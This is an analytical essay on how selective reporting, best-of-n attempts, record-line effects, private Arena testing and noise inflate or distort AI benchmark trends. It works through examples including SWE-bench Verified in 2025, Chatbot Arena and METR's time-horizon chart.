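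These figures compare the first and last points on a chart. A fitted line gives nearly the same result if the number of attempts grows by a steady factor each year. If every developer switches from one attempt to 100 halfway through, a line fitted to 20 evenly spaced models is 1.8 points a year too steep, because the switch raises every score in the second half and none in the first. The error is larger over shorter periods. The same switch within a single year adds five points to that year's rate, so a chart could show a sudden acceleration when only reporting has changed.

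More attempts can't produce spurious progress at this pace for long, though. Another hundredfold increase, from 100 attempts to 10,000, adds only 2.7 points. To add another five points in the next four years, developers would have to increase their attempts from 100 to about two million.

### Why the bias grows or shrinks

The number of attempts developers make depends partly on cost. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) assumes that an AI agent costs $2 per software task, so one run through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $1,000. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CORTEXA*, which describes the company's own coding agent, reports $3.28 per problem for that agent and about $20 for one from the start-up CodeStory. Ten full runs would cost about $16,000 with NVIDIA's agent and $100,000 with CodeStory's. The selection bias may grow if agents become cheaper to run,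 because developers can afford more attempts, and may shrink if each generation of agents costs more per task.

Leaderboard rules also limit attempts. Aider (2024), the maker of a coding assistant, reported 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and noted that the official leaderboard accepts only results obtained with one attempt per task and no hints. Eight days later it corrected its comparison chart, replacing some rivals' figures so that all met the same rule.

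Allowing several attempts per task can raise a score substantially. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* says that its agent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The second figure counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, which is more generous than reporting the best of three whole runs. With the 1.5 points of variation typical between runs on this benchmark, the best of three runs would be only about 1.3 points above the average, compared with the 5.1-point difference here. A chart with one-attempt scores for old agents and three-attempt scores for new ones would overstate progress by about five points.

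Under the one-attempt rule, a team can still run the whole test several times and submit its best run, so some bias can remain. An agent may also write several candidate fixes and choose one before anyone scores it. Customers benefit from that choice too, so the gain is real, although it uses more computing.

More competing models raise the bias only if they are close to the top. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) counted 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified by 18 September 2025, and Xu and colleagues' February 2026 snapshot has 173. But several of the August 2025 entries came from one simple agent that its makers tried with different language models, and these scored below the best, so they added no rivals for first place. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) gives better evidence of crowding near the top. By the middle of 2025, when the record was about 75%, small, medium-sized and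 large companies all had entries above 73%.

Crowding can also decrease. When a new model pulls several points ahead of its rivals, little of its lead is due to luck, and the bias falls until the others catch up. Over several years, the bias may rise and fall in this way without a long-term trend.

Smaller tests also make the bias larger. Xu and colleagues' results for LiveBench, a test that covers several subjects, come close to isolating the effect, because the same 81 models appear in every row:

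| Part of LiveBench | Tasks | Estimated excess of the top score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 50 | 3.86 |
| Coding | 128 | 1.11 |
| Language | 140 | 1.90 |
| All three pooled | 318 | 0.12 |

The number of tasks explains only part of this, since the leader is also much further ahead in the pooled ranking than in the separate ones. Still, a field will appear to speed up a little if it moves from long tests to short ones, and to slow down if it moves the other way. Comparing AI agents with past image-recognition models, which had much longer tests, would therefore overstate the agents' relative progress.

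As scores approach 100%, noise shrinks, and so does the bias from reporting the best of several attempts. On 500 tasks, the best of ten attempts averages about 53.4% when the true score is 50%, and about 96.5% when the true score is 95%. The excess falls from 3.4 points to 1.5, so a true gain of 45 points is measured as about 43. On a log-odds scale, the excess instead grows from 0.14 to 0.37, which makes the measured gain nearly 8% too large. Converting scores to log-odds to avoid the 100% ceiling therefore turns a small underestimate of progress into a small overestimate, even if developers always report the best of ten attempts.

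A change in the test procedure can alter the measured rate of progress, just as a change in selection can. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the organisation significantly upgraded the software in which it runs the models. Models tested after the upgrade may score higher than equally good models tested before it. Re-running the older models on the upgraded software would remove this difference.

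### A record line with no progress in it

Many charts show only the record, which adds a bias of its own. Suppose 100 equally good models come out one after another, 25 a year, each with two points of independent noise. No model is better than the first, but the record rises anyway:

| Models released so far | Average record, in points above the true score | Average number of records so far |
|---|---|---|
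| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The record after 100 models is the best of 100 scores, so it rises by the same five points as when one developer goes from one attempt to 100. Half of that rise happens by the sixth model. The record gains 3.9 points in the first year and only 1.1 over the next three years.

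Records set by luck alone become rarer as more models are released. If n models are equally good, the latest is as likely as any other to have the highest score, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n. For the hundredth model, that is one in a hundred. A record line made only of luck therefore has flat stretches that tend to grow longer. Luck alone can't explain a line that rises steadily for years, with records as frequent at the end as at the beginning, unless the number of releases grows exponentially.

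The climb can be partly genuine without being progress. Møllersen and Holsbø consider entrants whose true abilities are spread evenly between a low value a and a high value b. With m entrants, the best true ability averages

(m × b + a) ÷ (m + 1)

which moves towards b as m grows. If the spread is 2.5 points, the best of ten entrants is truly about one point better than a single entrant would be on average, and the best of 100 is only 0.2 points better again. The winner deserves part of its lead in this case, but the field has only drawn more often from the same pool.

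Real progress protects the record line, because old models stop being rivals. Take 20 models evenly spaced over four years, with two points of noise each:

| True progress (points a year) | Final record, in points above the newest model's true score | Rise of the record line (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10.1 |

When models improve by 10 points a year, each release is about two points better than the last, and only the latest two or three have a realistic chance of holding the record. The record's upward bias reaches 0.4 points almost at once and stays there, so it no longer affects the slope. When models barely improve, every old model can still hold the record, the bias keeps growing, and the record line rises 60% too fast. The distortion is greatest on benchmarks where progress has nearly stalled and in the first months of a new leaderboard,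 before the bias has settled.

### Gains that add up and gains that do not

People often judge progress by listing the improvements developers have announced. The reliability of such a list depends on what each improvement was measured against.

On a single leaderboard, each new record is compared with the previous one. If the records are s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, the gains are s₂ − s₁, s₃ − s₂ and s₄ − s₃. In this telescoping sum, every middle score is added once and subtracted once, so the total gain is the last score minus the first. If luck makes a middle record two points too high, its own gain is two points too large, and the later gains are two points too small in total. Only errors in the first and last scores affect the total, however many records lie between them.

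Research papers usually work differently. The researchers run their new method, run an older method for comparison (the "baseline"), and report the difference. The next paper does the same, and its score for the older method need not match the one that method's inventors announced. The sum of the claimed gains is then

last score − first baseline + the sum of (announced score − score as the next paper's baseline)

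with one such difference for every method in the middle. These differences are usually positive if researchers tune their own method carefully and run the baseline once with ordinary settings, and they accumulate with every paper.

Suppose ten methods follow one another, each truly one point better than the last, so the true total is 10 points. With two points of noise per attempt, the claims add up as follows:

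| How each gain is measured | Average claimed gain (points) | Sum of the ten gains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared leaderboard, every method scored once | 1.0 | 10 |
| Shared leaderboard, best of ten for every method | 1.0 | 10 |
| Best of ten for the new method, one fresh run of the baseline | 4.1 | 41 |
| Best of ten for the new method and for a fresh baseline | 1.0 | 10 |

In the third row, every paper overstates its gain by the same 3.1 points. The sum of the gains is still four times too large, because it counts this bias ten times. Researchers in several fields have found this pattern after re-running published methods side by side. A constant bias in the scores would not have this effect, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

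Ordinary noise also accumulates when each comparison uses a separate baseline. On a shared leaderboard, the sum of the ten gains depends on only two scores, so its standard error is 2.8 points. With a fresh baseline run for each comparison, the standard error is 8.9 points, even without selection.

Coding benchmarks have both kinds of claim. NVIDIA called its agent's 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified a new state of the art because it beat a 66% agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, a gain of 2.2 points. The leaderboard data in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* include an entry for the agent with the same score, dated 16 May 2025. By then the record was 70.4%, so on the leaderboard the entry was 2.2 points short of first place and added nothing to the record line. (The claim may well have been true when NVIDIA made it.)

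In *SWE Bench*, Blackbox AI reported a rise from 62.8% to 65.2%, 2.4 points above its own earlier result. The next leaderboard record after 62.8% was another team's 64.6%, a gain of 1.8 points. Adding the two gains gives 4.2 points, but both are measured from 62.8%, and the higher of the new scores is only 2.4 points above it.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2025

The record on SWE-bench Verified stood at 62.2% at the start of 2025. CodeStory had reached that score with its agent Aide, which AI Agent Index's *Aide* also describes as the state of the art on the benchmark, without giving a figure. Xu and colleagues count 13 increases in the top score over the year. The dated entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* show what they were:

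| Date in 2025 | Entry | Score | Gain on the previous record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Blackbox AI | 62.8% | 0.6 |
| 17 January | W&B Programmer | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| 16 March | Augment Agent | 65.4% | 0.8 |
| 15 April | OpenHands | 65.8% | 0.4 |
| 30 April | Zencoder | 70.0% | 4.2 |
| 15 May | Refact Agent | 70.4% | 0.4 |
| 19 May | Trae | 70.6% | 0.2 |
| 22 May | Claude 4 Opus with tools | 73.2% | 2.6 |
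| 3 June | Refact Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 1.2 |
| 12 June | Trae | 75.2% | 0.8 |
| 4 August | EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| 28 September | Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 78.8% | 2.0 |
| 5 December | Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 0.4 |

The list does not include Aide, but a starting point of 62.2% reproduces both figures that Xu and colleagues give. The median gain is 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 gains are smaller than the 0.9 points they subtract from the current leaders' score.

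Many of these records are very weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Four of them rest on one or two extra tasks out of 500. *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) announced first place for ByteDance's coding agent with 70.6%, one task more than the previous record. Trae's developers also report that repeated single-attempt results ranged from 60.6% to 62.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 52.4% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten of the year's 13 gains were smaller than the two-point range for Claude.

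Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims the state of the art should lead by more than the estimated inflation. That is sensible advice for claims of first place, but the count of seven small steps is weak evidence about the rate of progress. The previous record was inflated too, so the bias in a gain is the difference between the two inflations, which can be positive or negative. The 0.9-point estimate is also for the leaders in early 2026. Earlier leaders, such as those in March 2025, had different rivals, so their inflation may have differed.

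The year's total gain depends only on the starting and final records, because the gains in between add up to the difference. The record rose from 62.2% to 79.2%, or 17.0 points. The seven small gains contribute 3.6 of these points and the six larger ones 13.4. If all 107 entries on the list, about 40 of them from 2024, had been equally good, luck alone would have produced about one new record in 2025 and raised the top score by less than a point.

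How much of the 17.0 points is spurious depends on how much the inflation grew during the year:

| Assumed excess at the start of 2025 (points) | Assumed excess at the end (points) | True rise (points) | Spurious share of the reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 17.0 | none |
| 0 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 5% |
| 0 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 11% |
| 0 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 19% |

The 1.9 points are the highest estimate from Xu and colleagues' method under other settings. The 3.2 points include the 2.3 that a team would gain by running its agent ten times and submitting the best run. The last row therefore assumes that the December leaders did this and that CodeStory did not. The published results do not show that either assumption is true.

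The second row is probably closer to the truth than the first. Aide led the 2024 entries in the list by four points, with the next best at 58.2%. When the leader is that far ahead, choosing the top score inflates the record by only a few tenths of a point. By the end of 2025, two agents were tied for first and a third was 0.4 points behind, so the inflation had grown, but by less than a point, while the record rose by 17 points that year.

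Which results count as records matters about as much as luck. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* mentions that Anthropic had scored 70.3% with a more elaborate system when the leaderboard's record was Augment's own 65.4%. Including that score would remove three records from the table, shrink the 15 May gain to 0.1 points and move several months of apparent progress to the beginning of the year. The total gain would still be 17.0 points, because the first and last scores would not change. A late result matters more because it can change the total. If the series ended with Verdent's 81.2%, from three attempts per task, instead of 79.2%, the gain would be 19.0 points.

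Inflation is also a much larger share of the gains over a few months than over a year. The record rose by 13.0 points in the first half of 2025 and by 4.0 in the second, so a 0.9-point increase in inflation would be 5% of the year's rise but 22% of the rise since June. From October to December the record gained 0.4 points, which luck alone could easily have produced.

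## How much selective reporting has been found

Usually only the developer knows how many attempts it made before publishing a score. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, outsiders counted some of the undisclosed attempts.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to the site (later renamed LMArena, and now Arena) types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings:

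chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins 51.6%. The leading models are close together. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first-placed model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

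Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unnamed variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. From 5,800 votes collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The paper discloses that most of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

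How much the practice raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants average 1,200 points and who publishes the best. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20. These figures are inconsistent because the gain can only grow with the number of variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

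The part due to luck can be calculated from the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of its score is roughly 347 ÷ √votes. The table shows how far luck alone would raise the highest score among several equally good variants.

| Votes per variant | Standard error (points) | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | +17 | +22 | +25 |
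| 3,000 | 6.3 | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | +5 | +7 | +8 |

LMArena's 11 points are close to the 14 in the table for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The simulated gains are much larger because they include real differences between variants. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 1,000 votes, noise would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so it would account for 17% of the variance (11² ÷ 27²) and about eight of the 50 points. The other 42 points would reflect a real difference in how much voters like the chosen variant. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is fair for that part of the gain.

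Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in which they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena points out that the identical copies' error margins overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two copies with margins of about 21 points would differ by 12 points on average. But if a developer can publish only the higher score, the published result is biased upward, by about six points on average for two copies.

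In its first public reply, LMArena said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the reply did not address how a developer could choose which model to release by its score. In one case, the ranked model was not the one the public could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version as well.

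### What changed on Arena, and what nobody has counted

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before its release. The tag stays until the model has enough fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more: they wanted the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer can still test several private variants, and only the developer receives their results.

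Fresh votes remove luck because they played no part in choosing the variant. If the site counts private and fresh votes together, then

remaining luck = initial luck × private votes ÷ all votes

If 27 equally good variants each receive 1,000 private votes, luck raises the top variant's score by 22 points. Adding 2,000 new votes to the private ones would reduce that gain to about seven points, and discarding the private votes would remove it. Arena's published rules do not specify whether it keeps or discards them.

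There is no public time series of private testing. Singh and colleagues' counts cover only three months. They suspect the practice is older, partly because Google and OpenAI took first place from each other three times within eight days in November 2024, but that is indirect evidence. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives only totals of more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. That is fewer than one private test per public model, so most models probably had few privately tested variants, and Meta's 27 were exceptional.

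A worst case still gives an idea of the effect on the trend. Suppose the leading developers ran no private tests in 2023, and in 2025 each published the best of 27 equally good variants, based on 1,000 votes per variant, without collecting new votes for the winner. The top score would rise by 22 points through luck alone, or 11 points a year. If the true rise were 100 points a year, the measured rise would be 111. The 22 points would matter more within a single year's ranking, where they are about two fifths of the gap between first and twentieth place.

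Training on the site's own data could matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the style of Arena's. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% with 70% Arena data, a gain of about 200 points on the chess scale. The extra data brought little improvement on other kinds of task. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human voters, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's, but a high correlation does not show that a gain on one leaderboard would be equally large on the other.

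If the effect does carry over, fresh votes can't correct it, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. It could also grow as companies collect more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Developers of closed models received between 54% and 70% of it at different times between January 2024 and March 2025. These figures don't show how much of the data went into training.

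### Copies and hidden siblings

Banning private tests would not remove the incentive to submit many models. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can improve its chance of first place by publicly submitting copies of one model, even if every vote follows the site's statistical model exactly. Each copy receives different random votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score. Adding a copy also changes every model's mix of opponents, but this effect is small when there are many votes. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in rank after their developer submitted one or a few copies.

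One proposal is to ask developers to rank their own models. If the votes reverse a developer's order for two models, both receive the lower of the two scores. When identical copies score 1,069 and 1,052, the developer can't know in advance which will score higher, so it guesses the order correctly half the time. Its best score is then equally likely to be 1,069 or 1,052, which on average is no better than submitting one copy.

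Xu and colleagues estimate that top scores on ordinary benchmarks are inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points, but their estimates do not cover variants that never reached the leaderboard. Outsiders cannot count those variants, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant.

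The room for luck depends on how similar the variants are. In one family of five fine-tuned models, results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that the models were near-copies with little room for luck. But the Open LLM Leaderboard averages the scores of several benchmarks with equal weight, so a short benchmark adds much more noise than a long one. In this family, a mathematics test with 1,319 questions contributed 91% of the noise, compared with 9% from a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The models agreed much less on the short test, so the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46.

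The formula for the best of several similar models implies that choosing the best of 27 variants raises the score by 0.6 standard errors if the correlation is 0.90 and by 1.5 if it is 0.46. The estimate is fragile. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated each subject in the general-knowledge test as a block, because a model may be good or bad at a whole subject. At a 5% significance level, they find that 27 variants are equivalent to between five and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

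They then checked 394 pairs of leaderboard neighbours from different developers. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Even assuming the developer had tried no other variants, only three leads were statistically significant. One was the first-placed model's lead, of 2.61 standard errors. In the basic calculation, it would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants whose scores all had correlations of at least 0.56, but not with Meta's 27. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs lowers that limit from 17 to eight.

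Ordinary noise already makes the order of most neighbours in the ranking uncertain, so hidden selection makes little difference to what we can conclude about how they compare. The audit does not estimate how many variants anyone tried, so it provides no evidence that selection has grown.

### Do repeated experiments score lower?

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared several hundred published scores with the scores other researchers got when they repeated the work. Roughly one repeat in seven gave exactly the original score, about three in five scored worse, and about a quarter scored better. If published errors were pure noise, repeats would score higher about as often as lower.

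Leaving out the identical scores, about 70% of the repeats were worse. Suppose that the original and the repeat have equal noise and the original also has a constant upward bias. Then

share of repeats that score lower = Φ(bias ÷ (√2 × standard error))

A share of 70% implies a bias of about 0.7 standard errors. That is between the bias from publishing the better of two equal attempts (0.56) and the best of three (0.85). On a 500-task test with scores near 80%, this bias would be about 1.3 percentage points.

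The calculation probably overstates the role of luck. People who repeat an experiment often lack the original code, data or settings, and an incomplete reconstruction is more likely to lower a score than raise it. Several scores may also come from one pair of papers, so one missing detail can lower them all. The split is good evidence that published scores tend to be too high, but it pools papers from different years, so it doesn't show whether the bias was growing.

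Choosing a favourable random seed is one way to get a score that others won't reproduce. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) tested up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and found some unusually favourable ones. In theory, the best of 10,000 equal attempts is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. Fregonara and colleagues measured a standard deviation between runs of 0.21 to 0.29 points on the same benchmark, so the best of 10,000 seeds would gain about a point and the best of 100 between 0.5 and 0.7 points. Their runs also varied the data, so the effect of the seed alone may be smaller.

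Selecting the luckiest training seed has probably become less important at the frontier as training costs have risen, because a developer can't afford to train a frontier model from scratch 100 times. Developers can still afford to choose among cheaper fine-tuned variants, like those Meta tested on Arena.

Fregonara and colleagues also list well-known projects that, according to their code or papers, chose models or settings using the same data as the final score. The team behind BERT, a 2018 language model, chose the settings that did best on the development questions of the GLUE benchmark and, for GLUE's smaller tasks, the best of several random restarts. The RoBERTa team kept the version that scored highest on the questions used for its reported score. Several image-model teams in 2021 and 2022 similarly selected on ImageNet's validation images, which they label the "test" set in their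 code. The practice was therefore common by 2019 at the latest, and it makes later trends steeper only if it has grown since.

### Claimed gains that came to little

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) examined research on document retrieval, the task of finding the texts that answer a query. They collected results that papers at two leading conferences had reported on standard test collections between 1998 and 2008. The papers reported improvements in dozens of experiments, often statistically significant ones, but the scores gave little evidence that retrieval had improved over the decade.

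The main cause was weak baselines. Each test collection had been made for a competition years earlier, and researchers often compared their new method with a system worse than that competition's median entry. Only a handful of the new results beat the competition's best automatic system. Each paper could therefore report a real gain over its own baseline while the field barely improved.

A chart of the scores would have revealed the problem because it would have been nearly flat. A weak baseline makes the gain look larger without changing the new method's score. This case is therefore a reason to track progress by plotting scores from a common test against time rather than by listing claimed improvements.

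The second case is less reassuring for trend charts. Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, so that a search with a photo of one bird finds other birds of the same species. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reviewed four years of papers that claimed large advances, often more than double the accuracy of methods about a decade old. The newer methods often used more powerful neural networks than the older methods they were compared with. Many papers also checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value.

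Musgrave and colleagues retrained old and new methods with the same network, tuned them all the same way on separate data, and repeated the runs to get error bars. The older methods did almost as well as the newest, and the paper calls the real improvement over the years "marginal at best".

Published scores in this field did rise, and part of the rise was real for anyone using the systems, since a better network finds better matches. But that part came from general advances in image recognition, not from the new training methods that the papers credited. A trend chart of whole systems correctly includes the better networks, but it would be badly wrong as a history of metric-learning methods. Reporting the best score reached during training was a separate error, which overstated the performance of whole systems as well.

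Both cases show that a field can keep making misleading comparisons for years. Neither includes a yearly estimate of the bias, so they can't show whether it grew or was large from the start.

### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A developer can also choose which tests to report. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked more than 55 language models on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and there were almost 60 different top threes, counting order.

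Leaving out the other four makes the model look better overall, even without luck in individual scores. A model may truly be better at some tasks than others, and an independent tester who repeated the chosen four would confirm their scores.

Suppose a new model gains three points on average across eight benchmarks, with a standard deviation of three points between them. If the developer reports only the four best gains, their average is 5.2 points. If the next four releases improve by the same amount and each reports its four best gains over its predecessor, the five claimed gains add up to 26 points, although the true total is 15. Most of the excess would disappear if every release reported the same four benchmarks, because choosing those that favoured the first model would not inflate later gains.

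Dehghani and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in fields without an agreed set of benchmarks, such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers have more freedom to choose tasks and scoring methods that suit their models. The study compares subsets of tasks, not what developers reported from year to year, so it shows how much room there is for selective reporting but doesn't measure how much occurred.

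### Developers' scores against independent re-runs

If developers report their luckiest runs, independent re-runs should score lower on average, because the luck does not repeat. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those of independent runs. That is reassuring, but the test has only 198 questions, and a single run at 80% accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a bias of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

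Differences are larger on more complex tests, and most of the known causes are not random. They include the scaffold and the programming interface through which the tester reaches the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

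Models being compared are sometimes tested on different tasks. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The true effect is probably much smaller than either extreme, unless the missing tasks were unusually hard to solve.

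A faulty test can also raise a score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's full version history, including later changes, and the model read the existing solutions from it. Rerunning the model in the same environment would probably have given another high score.

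Which kind of re-run lowers a score therefore helps to identify the cause:

| Why the developer's score is high | Re-run with the developer's set-up | Re-run with a standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published a lucky run | lower on average | lower on average |
| The developer used a better scaffold or interface | about the same | lower |
| The test environment leaked answers | about the same | lower if the standard environment has no leak |

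Only the first row describes choosing results that were high by chance. A gap between a developer's score and an independent score from a different set-up can't be used to tell the three apart.

The independent score may also be the wrong one, because outside testers often reach open models through hosting companies that introduce errors. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open model, through many hosts on GPQA Diamond. According to The Decoder, the model scored about 80% on the best host and below 40% on two others. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when busy. Epoch AI counted refused requests as wrong answers in this experiment, but does not do so for the scores it normally publishes.

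Hosts ran established models more reliably than new ones, and bugs in a new model's set-up tend to be fixed over time. Testers want to score new models immediately, so a model's first independent score is more likely to be too low. This tends to lower the most recent points on a chart of independent scores, and errors at that end affect the slope most. On a chart of developers' own scores, the most recent points may be too high if selective reporting has increased. However, Epoch AI's comparison does not track the gap between developers' and independent scores from year to year.

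## Noise and selection in METR's time-horizon trend

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of time horizons the most famous chart in AI. METR tests models itself, so developers can't submit only the best of several private attempts, and the chart avoids much of the selection bias that inflates leaderboards. It still contains plenty of noise, and several known errors affect new models more than old ones.

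*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

### From test results to a doubling time

Since January 2026, METR's task set has contained 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model tries each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

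METR turns these results into a trend in two steps. It starts by fitting a curve to each model separately:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely.

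For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. Its success rate is 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The curve then gives the model an 81% chance on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour one. Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a lot. With the same β, solving 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50% would raise the horizon to nearly 24 hours.

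In the second step, METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that had the longest horizon so far when they were released. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time in years. The same formula as before gives the slope's standard error, with errors measured in doublings instead of percentage points.

Most of the noise comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of model-task pairs had the same result on every attempt, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts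 were independent. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore add little information.

### Why a factor of two matters so little

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, published a list of limitations on METR's website. He wrote that people overstate the precision of the measurements. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

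He still stands by the slope because the horizons range over several orders of magnitude, and the arithmetic supports him. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview three years later, the estimate rose from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours. Using 16 hours, that is a factor of 274, or 8.1 doublings, one every 4.4 months. If the last estimate is twice too high, there were 7.1 doublings, one every 5.1 months. If it is twice too low, there were 9.1, one every 4.0 months. A twofold error therefore changes the rate by only about an eighth, though it makes a single horizon nearly useless for planning.

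Fitting a line to all the models narrows this further. An error of up to a factor of two either way at 95% confidence corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. Eleven models spread evenly over the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, with independent errors of that size, would give the slope a standard error of 0.18 doublings a year. METR's doubling time for this period is 131 days, so the 95% interval would be roughly 116 to 149 days. METR's own interval is wider, at 107 to 161 days. METR computes it by redrawing the tasks at random, and because the models share tasks, one unusual draw can shift the results of several models at once.

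Noise can distort comparisons between neighbouring models. Lee points out that the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. If either estimate is off by a factor of two, the true gain could have been zero or two doublings instead of one.

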